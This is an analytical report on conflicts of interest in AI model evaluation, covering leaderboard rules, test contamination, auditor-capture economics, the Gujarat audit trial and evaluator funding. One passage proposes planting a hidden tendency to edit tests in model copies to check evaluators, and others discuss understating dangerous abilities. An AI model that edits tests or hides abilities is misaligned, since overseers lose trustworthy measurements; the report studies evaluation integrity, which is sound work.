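Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, added rules for models that appear on the site shortly before release. The developer must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the score if it finds a difference. Arena also stopped showing models more often simply because they ranked higher, with some exceptions. These rules address the Llama 4 problem and part of the unequal access.

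Arena did not adopt the study's main recommendation, to publish the score of every version tested. Arena's policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete. Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. But once the test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it or withhold the score.

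Arena began selling evaluations to developers and other companies in September 2025, five months after the study. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and that it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI (LMArena, 2026). Its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

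Arena now ranks agents too, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* shows how a reasonable correction can favour Arena's customers. One score used to measure only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so agents got no credit for making fewer mistakes. On 30 September 2026 Arena changed the score to cover more of the conversation, noting that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections. The new rule is plainly better, but readers could judge its effect more easily if Arena published the ranking under both rules for a while.

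### Firms that sell training data and publish rankings

Scale AI sells human-written training data to model developers and has also published rankings of AI models, called SEAL, based on private prompts and expert graders. In June 2025 Meta, which builds AI models, bought 49% of Scale for roughly $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work.

There is no public evidence that Scale passed test material to a client or favoured its part-owner, though a vendor in its position could do either. Bias could also arise without misconduct if the same experts write a client's training answers and later grade answers for the ranking, since they may prefer models that answer in the style they taught. Scale could test for this by asking graders who have never worked for the client to score a sample of the same answers.

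Design Arena, which ranks models by people's votes on their designs, is a possible case from 2026. Sacra's investor research piece *Design Arena conflict of interest* reports that Design Arena licenses data to the developers it ranks, and that they are its main paying customers. This is weak evidence from a single secondary source, and it shows a motive to favor those developers but no effect on scores. Gray Swan's work with Nvidia on most of the tests in its tracker raises a similar concern, although Nvidia's own models did badly in the tracker.

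### How a hosted model exposes the test

Every prompt to a hosted model reaches its developer's servers, so the developer can obtain test material without being given the test files. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing Cohere's own records of 197,217 conversations that had reached its models through Arena.

An agent test reveals more to the developer than a single question does. In the coding example, the harness sends the model a record of the work so far at each step, including the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands. By the end, the developer's servers have received the task, much of the project and every attempted repair. The held-out tests stay on the grading machine, but the developer could still prepare its next model by asking programmers to solve the same tasks, since answers are often easier to produce than good questions. The developer may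 be able to identify the test from just the evaluator's account name or a burst of similar requests.

The same applies to problems that Epoch calls held out. For the Tier 4 test, Epoch's staff entered the problems into the web apps of OpenAI, Google and xAI, which sent the text to all three companies' servers. Nobody has shown that any of the companies looked at it, and Epoch kept the solutions private. After a first test on a hosted model, though, an evaluator can guarantee only that the answers are secret, and must rely on the developer to keep the questions secret.

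### Public tests and private tests

Publishing a test doesn't solve the problem, because public tests end up in training data. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software faults for models to repair, and found that frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training, The Decoder reported. The audit also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks examined had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. Any competent outsider could have checked these tasks and published the errors.

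FrontierMath also had errors in 42% of its problems. In June 2026, 19 months after announcing the benchmark, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12. Secrecy limited who could find these errors, though it did not cause them. OpenAI could examine most of the set, while outside mathematicians could examine only the few public examples.

When a test is private, readers have to trust its owner that the questions make sense, the answers are right, and no developer has already seen them. They could check these things themselves if the test were public.

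### Canary strings and fresh questions

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that the evaluator puts in every test file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on the material. But filtering works only if the developer chooses to do it, and it misses questions that people copy to forums without the string, as they often do. A model trained on those copies may have learned the answers even if it can't complete the string. Canary strings are easy enough to add to every test, but they mainly prevent accidental contamination.

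Refreshing a test means replacing its questions regularly, ideally with material from after the model's training. For the coding agent, the evaluator could use faults that programmers found last month. Arena receives new prompts every day, which should make it hard to memorise, but Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Their training experiment suggests a larger weakness, which is that a model can learn what kind of question to expect without having seen the exact one. New questions also make scores from different months harder to compare, unless the evaluator retests some older models.

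A more radical approach is to set problems that nobody has solved, so there is no known solution to leak. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduced 14 such problems in mathematics, each with a public prompt and a program that checks proposed answers. Schmidt Sciences funded the work with a grant. Epoch sells access to the checking programs but promises to offer it uniformly, with no exclusive deals. The method works only where a program can verify a correct answer, and Epoch has to retire each problem once somebody solves it. It can show that an AI system has done something new, but it doesn't produce a score for ranking models.

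### No-logging agreements and escrow

In a no-logging agreement, the developer promises not to store the evaluator's prompts. This directly addresses exposure through hosted models, and developers already offer business customers similar terms, but compliance is hard to check. One FrontierMath contributor wrote under the LessWrong post that even a written promise not to train would not reassure him much, because outsiders could not verify it and developers often don't notice what they are training on. Another commenter answered that a written promise would at least raise the legal risk if a whistleblower later exposed a breach. The agreement should therefore be in writing. It should also forbid using the prompts to choose between trial versions, cover copies kept for security monitoring, and let an outsider inspect the logging settings. Attestation could eventually let evaluators verify some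 of what they now have to trust the developer to do.

Under escrow, a neutral party that neither builds models nor sells data to developers holds the test questions and answers. It runs every developer's model under the same conditions and publishes a hash of the test files beforehand, so that nobody can change them later without detection. Outside experts can inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, which might have revealed FrontierMath's error rate much earlier. If 42% of problems are faulty, a sample of 20 will contain about eight faulty ones. After a fixed period, the neutral party publishes the old questions so that anyone can check them.

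Escrow cannot keep the questions from a developer that hosts its own model, so escrow must be combined with a no-logging agreement or a copy of the model on neutral machines. OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems it commissioned, and Epoch needs OpenAI's permission to show them to an outside reviewer. A sponsor with that right can block inspection of a test used to score its own model, so an escrow contract should let the escrow holder decide who may inspect the test.

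## Auditors chosen and paid by those they audit: models and field evidence

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. No one has shown that either payment changed a score, or been able to repeat the assessments without the payment and compare the results. Researchers have made such comparisons in other industries. Factories, bond issuers and listed companies have long chosen and paid the people who check them, and in the Indian state of Gujarat the regulator let four economists change that arrangement for about half the factories in a large trial.

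### What an unfavourable report costs

Suppose an evaluator finds a problem that its client would rather not see in print. If the evaluator reports it, the chance of keeping the client's future work, worth L, falls by d. If the evaluator leaves it out, somebody finds out with probability q, and the evaluator pays a penalty P. An evaluator that cares only about money reports honestly when

q × P > d × L

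If an auditor has $2 million of future work at stake and an honest report lowers its chance of keeping that work by 50 percentage points, honesty costs it $1 million on average. If a dishonest report has a 5% chance of being detected, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter it. A small nonprofit cannot pay that much, and threatening it with more than it owns has no further effect. It is often easier to raise the chance of detection or reduce the amount of work an auditor stands to lose by being honest.

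| Arrangement | Fall in the chance of future work | Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the evaluator, few checks | 50 points | 5% | over $20 million |
| Client chooses, somebody re-checks one report in five | 50 points | 20% | over $5 million |
| A neutral body chooses, few checks | 5 points | 5% | over $2 million |
| A neutral body chooses and re-checks one report in five | 5 points | 20% | over $0.5 million |

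The rows with re-checks assume that a re-check always exposes a false report. The inequality also leaves out the evaluator's conscience and customers who value strictness. An evaluator with many such customers might gain work by upsetting one client.

### Rewards that are hard to see

The inequality greatly simplifies an argument from the economics of organisations. Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, revised and published in 1986) describes an owner who wants to know how many of a worker's pieces are faulty and hires an inspector to examine a sample. If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the inspector, a fixed salary is enough to keep the inspector honest, because the inspector gains nothing by lying.

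The problem arises when the worker can secretly reward the inspector. If the owner pays the worker less for each reported fault, the worker and the inspector do better by reporting few faults and sharing the money. An owner with no other information about quality then learns nothing from the inspector and would not hire one. If the owner can observe something else related to quality, the owner can tie the inspector's pay to it and recover part of the information.

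Tirole says that the secret reward is rarely cash, because cash leaves evidence. He gives the example of defence contractors who hire civil servants they have dealt with. The hiring is public, but the contractor can always say that the civil servant is talented. Two parties who expect to deal with each other for years can also keep an unspoken bargain more easily, so he argues that organisations have reason to keep such relationships short. Outside consultants are less prone to these bargains, but they often have limited access to information. AI evaluators face the same trade-off between independence and access.

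Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, apply the argument to a regulator that reports to a legislature about a monopoly's costs. The regulator either learns the true costs or learns nothing. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it knows and say that it found nothing. Suppose the firm would lose S if the truth came out, and each dollar of benefit to the regulator costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, because bribes are risky and favours are wasteful. The most the firm can offer is then

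S / (1 + λ)

If S is $10 million and λ is 1, the regulator can gain up to $5 million by keeping quiet. The legislature can pay the regulator at least that much for reporting an unwelcome finding, or it can reduce S. The first result that Laffont and Tirole (1991) list in the published version is that organisations protect themselves in the second way, by reducing what interest groups stand to gain or lose from regulation.

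Hiding a finding is especially easy in AI evaluation because a test can miss a dangerous ability for many innocent reasons. An evaluator can try less hard to elicit the ability and report the result without writing anything false.

In a later model, *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) find that a firm may prefer to influence regulators with the prospect of a lucrative job rather than a bribe, because everyone can see it hire lenient regulators and expect it to do so again. Allowing or forbidding such a job based on what the regulator reported is usually more efficient in the model than banning all such jobs. An AI developer that often recruits from its evaluators could create the same expectation without making anyone an offer.

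### Honest evaluators and a biased result

The published result can be biased even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer commissions several assessments, each correct on average but subject to chance, and publishes only the most favourable one. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected excess of the best of n results, in standard deviations, is

E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

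where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. This gives about 0.56 for two assessments, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

Suppose the coding agent discussed earlier can repair 60% of the faults in some large population. If an outside body tests it on 100 randomly chosen faults, the result will have a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points. If the developer commissions five such tests from five different bodies and publishes only the best result, the published score will average about 66%. With ten tests, it will average between 67% and 68%. If the tests measured a dangerous ability, the developer would publish the lowest result, which would tend to understate the ability.

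Selection has a larger effect when a decision depends on a threshold. If an agent is above a danger threshold but a single honest assessment has a 30% chance of placing it below, the chance that at least one of five independent assessments does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

The excess is smaller if the assessments' errors are correlated, as they would be if every evaluator used the same tasks. If the correlation is ρ, the figures above are multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at a correlation of 0.5 the excess for ten assessments falls from 1.54 to about 1.09. Shared errors reduce the differences between assessments, but they also make all ten wrong in the same way.

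Economists have studied this selection in the market for credit ratings. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a market in which agencies report honestly and the issuer of a security publishes only the best ratings. The agencies mostly agree about simple securities, so the issuer gains little by shopping around, but they disagree more about complicated ones, and published ratings become inflated. Agent evaluations resemble the complicated securities, since reasonable choices about the harness and the counting rule can change a result severalfold.

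If developers had to register each assessment before it began, they would find it hard to hide poor results. Even knowing only the number of assessments would help, because a reader who knew that a score was the best of five could subtract the amount by which the best of five is expected to exceed the average.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that most compromised auditors do not decide to lie. An auditor accepts one doubtful item to keep a good client, the next seems normal by comparison, and the auditor believes throughout that these judgements are impartial. They call this process moral seduction. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) describes experiments in which people judged doubtful accounts more leniently when they only imagined working for the company.

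Auditors who do not know they are biased will not compare the penalty with the lost business, so raising the penalty may have little effect on them. Removing the tie to the client or showing them how their results compare with someone else's should work better. But the experiments used imagined relationships and short cases, and professionals may behave differently when their reputation is at stake and a colleague will read the file. The article by Moore and his co-authors is theoretical and built largely on other people's findings.

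### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke. As safeguards, the board recertified audit teams every two years, no auditor could serve one factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose the right to audit.

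These rules did not make the reports reliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said so before the trial. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

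The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new four-part system and left the other 240 under the old one.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover an honest audit with a small margin.
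3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves.

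| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' compliance rate over that in back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Final readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | 57% | 60% |

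Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of particle readings as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, which is strong evidence that they made some of them up. The back-checks showed no such cluster, as they would have if factories were aiming to stay barely legal. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

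Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported legal readings 18 percentage points less often at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. It is therefore unlikely that the reform merely attracted more honest auditors. A within-firm comparison of the gap between audits and back-checks gave an estimate in the same direction, but it was less certain (p = 0.12).

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because waste water became cleaner. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

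The penalties explain this pattern. When the board found pollution above ten times the limit, it closed the factory, threatened to close it or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. When pollution was below one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10% of cases. The worst polluters had the most to fear from an accurate report, and they cleaned up. Factories slightly over the limit had little to fear because the board would probably do little.

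The trial tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose suddenly by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay alone would have done little, since an auditor could keep the extra money or pass part of it back to the factory. They estimate that honest work raised an auditor's costs by about $520 per factory, more than the $420 average increase in pay.

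About 30% of the factories in each group filed no audit, although the law allowed the board to close them for it. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, but they say these figures rest on strong assumptions.

According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, the board approved random allocation, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the board's guidelines now require random assignment. The board's adoption of these reforms does not prove that they kept working, and the trial's results on reports and emissions cover only its first two years.

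The trial is also relevant to the psychological account. Duflo and colleagues designed it partly to learn whether auditors' ties to a client survive a change in incentives, and found that they mostly do not. But an auditor who writes down a reading without taking it knows that he is making it up. The trial therefore provides little evidence about auditors who sincerely interpret ambiguous cases in a client's favour, which is closer to the work of reading an agent's transcript.

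### Who pays for bond ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the borrowers. Moody's switched first, and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), followed in 1974. For a few years, borrowers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After S&P began to charge borrowers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only where the conflict of interest was greater, for bonds that would bring higher fees or had lower credit quality.

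That last result is the most convincing, because a general change of outlook at S&P would probably have raised other ratings too. But the study relies on one switch by one agency, during an unsettled period for the American economy. It also doesn't show that the higher ratings were less accurate, since S&P may have been too severe before.

Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies, both from 2011, with similar results. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities backed by bundles of loans or bonds. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between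 the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. A separate team within the same organisation can apparently see what the client team overlooks, though someone still has to act on its view.

### Auditors of company accounts

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its accounts proved false. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. In *Making environmental audits honest*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues group Enron's auditors with the rating agencies that gave top ratings to their clients' poor products before the 2008 financial crisis.

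A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its business. The prospect of ruin had not prevented the audit failure. The partners in charge may have thought discovery unlikely, had more to gain from Enron than the firm as a whole did, or persuaded themselves that the accounts were acceptable. One famous scandal cannot show which explanation is right or how often auditors resist a client.

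Evidence on whether auditors favour the management of the companies that pay them is mixed. Koivula and Tlaie state that research on financial auditing shows a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management. However, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant sign of such bias when they studied American companies in financial distress. An auditor who seriously doubts that a company can stay in business must say so in a going-concern opinion, which may frighten off lenders. If fees bought leniency, auditors who received higher fees from a company should have issued fewer of these opinions. The researchers found no significant relationship between the opinions and either total fees or fees for consulting and other non-audit services. They suggest that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation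 outweighed the value of keeping the client.

Other work from the same period found signs of bias. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, reported that companies which bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat profit forecasts and made larger discretionary adjustments to their accounts. This evidence is indirect because some companies beat forecasts honestly and researchers have to estimate which adjustments were discretionary.

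Client payment may do the most harm where a false report is unlikely to be discovered, which would reconcile much of this evidence. A bankruptcy soon after a clean audit is public, and investors will sue. In Gujarat, hardly anyone repeated an auditor's measurements before the experiment, and Enron's accounts were complicated enough to mislead outsiders for years. This is an interpretation of a few very different studies, and nobody has tested it across all three industries.

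The study of going-concern opinions compared companies that all paid their own auditors, some more than others, so it could not reveal a bias common to all auditors whom clients choose. The Gujarat trial could, because some auditors there had no client to please.

### Applying the evidence to AI evaluators

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently under different terms, and this is the finding that transfers most easily to AI evaluation. A good reputation is therefore weak assurance that an AI evaluator would be equally strict under any contract. Certification and rotation are also weak assurance, since Gujarat had both while its auditors were inventing readings. Koivula and Tlaie recommend both for AI assessors, but in addition to changing who selects and pays them.

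A cluster of results just below a threshold can also reveal bias when nobody knows the true values. If developers had to adopt costly safeguards above some score, an outsider could check whether unusually many published scores were just below it. This check needs many comparable reports, and AI evaluators have so far published few.

Random assignment requires several suitable auditors to draw from. In Gujarat, more than 30 audit firms took part each year, and more volunteered for the new system than it could use. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier agent, and they have different specialities. A lottery between Apollo Research and SecureBio would make little sense for a question about biology. If there were only three qualified candidates, a developer could also keep on good terms with all of them. Where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's affairs, Duflo and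 colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year, which would give up some of the protection of a short relationship.

One possible advantage of a small field is that a well-known evaluator has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this in principle but note that, in the United States, reporting was not reliable without oversight even in very concentrated markets.

Back-checks are even harder to copy for AI agents. Two competent technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but evaluators of agents often have no agreed measure to check against. METR, for example, got time horizons from 11.3 to more than 270 hours from the same runs. A second evaluator could regrade saved work, which would expose invented or carelessly scored results, but regrading could not show that the first evaluator had chosen suitable tasks or tried hard enough to bring out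 a dangerous ability.

One alternative is to test evaluators on cases where the right answer is already known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. In an AI assessment, a neutral body could have a developer add a known fault, such as a hidden tendency to edit tests, to some copies of a model without telling the evaluator which ones. An evaluator that did not report the fault would lack either skill or candour, and the neutral body would have a reason to look more closely. The method would test only for faults that somebody had thought to plant, and the neutral body would need the developer's help to plant them.

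The largest difference is that AI evaluators can lose more than money, and some take no fees from developers. An evaluator that writes an unfavourable report may lose early access to the next model, conversations with the staff who built it, or the publication that such access makes possible. In the inequality, L is then the value of access, and d stays high as long as the developer decides who gets access.

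This limits what a pooled fund can achieve. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which by their estimate would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. This would break the direct link between an assessor's report and its fee. But if contributions are voluntary, companies can shrink a fund whose assessors they dislike. A company can also still give the chosen assessor an older model, less time or no access to its staff.

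In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the audits from sources other than the factories, and a factory could not choose its own auditor without breaking the rules. Auditors could measure the smoke with their own equipment. To put AI evaluators in a similar position, the fund or a regulator would have to control access as well as payment. It would set in advance which version of a model the assigned evaluator receives, for how long, and with what help. The developer would then have much less to offer in return for a lenient report, though it could still offer the evaluator a job.

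## Who runs and who pays for AI evaluations

When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards and cites the tests behind those claims. A 2026 mapping study, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, identified who ran each evaluation in 75 public system cards and who funded the evaluator. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, meaning the developer ran them itself.

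### Who appears in system cards

The remaining 166 or so evaluations average about two per card, and the same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards. Brundage and colleagues likewise found only a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. Readers can compare results more easily when one body assesses several developers, but that body's mistakes also affect all of those developers, as Irregular's open internet connection did.

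Some of these outside evaluators receive money from developers they help evaluate. Overall, the funding comes from the same small set of foundations, companies and governments. Some concentration would occur even if funders chose evaluators at random. To account for this, researchers commonly use a computer to reassign the funding links at random thousands of times and count how often the result is as concentrated as the real network. The study found significantly more concentration than chance would produce. However, few foundations are interested in AI risk, so the same names would recur even if every grant were well chosen. The result shows that evaluators share a few sources of income, but not that any funder influenced a finding.

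The 68% figure counts evaluations, so a quick multiple-choice test counts as much as an investigation lasting several weeks. It also excludes any outside report that developers choose not to cite in their cards. Some evaluations are hard to classify. For example, an outside organisation built FrontierMath, but OpenAI paid for it and produced the o3 score that it reported.

The study's map includes only ties that evaluators and funders disclose. In November 2024, Epoch AI's contract barred it from naming OpenAI as FrontierMath's sponsor, so a map based on public documents that month would have shown no link between the two. Undisclosed payments could only add links between developers and evaluators, so the study gives a minimum count of those links. Including these payments would not necessarily make the funding look more concentrated, since a secret funder might appear nowhere else on the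 map.

### Donors, investors and governments

Donations provide most of METR's funding. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 (CNBC, 2026). The figures are not strictly comparable, because a commitment is a promise and may cover several years. Large gifts also arrive irregularly. In October 2024 the research organisation RAND announced about $38 million from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors, for a joint project with METR (RAND, 2024).

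Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR refuses money from the companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies give METR access to their models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for.

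Developers give evaluators free tokens and access to unreleased models, and the access is probably more important. If METR ran the 228 tasks of its older suite eight times each, at an assumed $50 per run, it would pay about $91,000 per model, which it could afford. But it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Adan and colleagues count a project as at most partly independent if somebody could withdraw the infrastructure it needs. By that standard, an evaluator testing an unreleased model is at most partly independent, even if it has never taken a fee.

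METR refuses fees but still gets access to developers' models. Its *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, describes a risk assessment that drew on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But nonprofits depend on donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article that cites tax filings, reports that revenue at Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood's assets had fallen from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, and at that rate the remaining assets would last a little over two years. The fall in revenue may exaggerate the problem, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year it is promised.

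METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Apollo Research's total funding is less well publicised, so outsiders cannot easily judge how badly it would be affected if OpenAI ended their agreement.

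Commercial evaluators can raise money from investors instead. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do work in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, and CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year. Investors expect a return, so a company like this eventually has to please its customers. A bank choosing between models wants a strict test, while a developer would prefer one that makes its own model look good.

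Nonprofits such as Epoch AI also sell services. Epoch AI aims to charge companies at least as much as industry consultants do and spends the profits mainly on its public research. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Developers have also paid for new tests. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* describes a programme Anthropic launched in 2024 to fund outside organisations that build evaluations. Such a programme increases the supply of tests, but the developer chooses which proposals to fund and so influences which risks the tests cover.

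Government institutes are funded by taxes. The British government set aside an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which says it has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams. Such an institute doesn't need fees or donations, but it still has to ask developers for access, and its budget depends on ministers who may want to attract AI investment.

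### Accenture's work for Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the work directly.

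Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives the purpose as building capacity in independent evaluation. Accenture's press release describes the money much more broadly, as an investment in AI safety, so readers cannot treat the $1 billion as Faculty's fee.

Accenture and Anthropic were already selling AI services together. In December 2025 they launched a joint business group, and Accenture committed to training 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture also markets Cyber.AI, a security product it launched with Anthropic. Stanciuc adds that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

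The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that researchers signed the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators on the day of Anthropic's announcement, and that these conditions rule out "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

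These commercial ties may matter more than the fee. Even a fee of $200 million a year would be only 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue, which is about $70 billion. But Accenture sells services built on Claude, and its clients might buy fewer of them if its own evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe. Accenture would then lose income even if Anthropic welcomed the criticism and renewed the contract. Paying Faculty through a neutral fund would not remove this conflict.

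Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. Accenture therefore has less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but both partnerships give it an interest in businesses trusting AI.

Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent and there is no settled system for funding it. CNBC quotes the company as saying, "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic also points out that the agreement is not exclusive. It will work with other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Both companies argue that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI is valuable, and Accenture also cites Faculty's experience of testing models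 for leading developers.

These answers explain why Anthropic wants Accenture and why it pays directly, but they don't address the joint business. More evaluators would reduce the problem if they examined the same questions as Faculty and published their results separately. If each evaluator covered a different subject, readers would still depend on Faculty alone for its subject.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. By this account, Faculty would not meet the funding criterion. In October, Anthropic described its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as being at an early stage, with more limited access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level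 access in AI safety push*.

### Shares, jobs and shared donors

Even an evaluator that takes no fees may have staff with a financial interest in a developer. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some assessors may come from AI companies and usually have to wait before they can sell their shares in a former employer. If a researcher holds $2 million of such shares and an unfavourable report lowers their value by 3%, the researcher loses $60,000. Few reports would move the price that much. An evaluator can keep the researcher out of assessments of that company, though this is harder when only a few colleagues have the necessary skills.

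Organisations can also hold shares. Epoch AI holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. This gives it a stake in the industry's growth, but little reason to favour one developer over another. Nobody has shown that the holdings affected a result.

Staff often move from developers to evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* mentions Joe Benton, who recently joined from Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who came from DeepMind. Former employees know where a company's problems are likely to be, but they may also have friends there or sympathise with how it works. Evaluators who may move to a developer have a more direct motive to be lenient, as did the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic.

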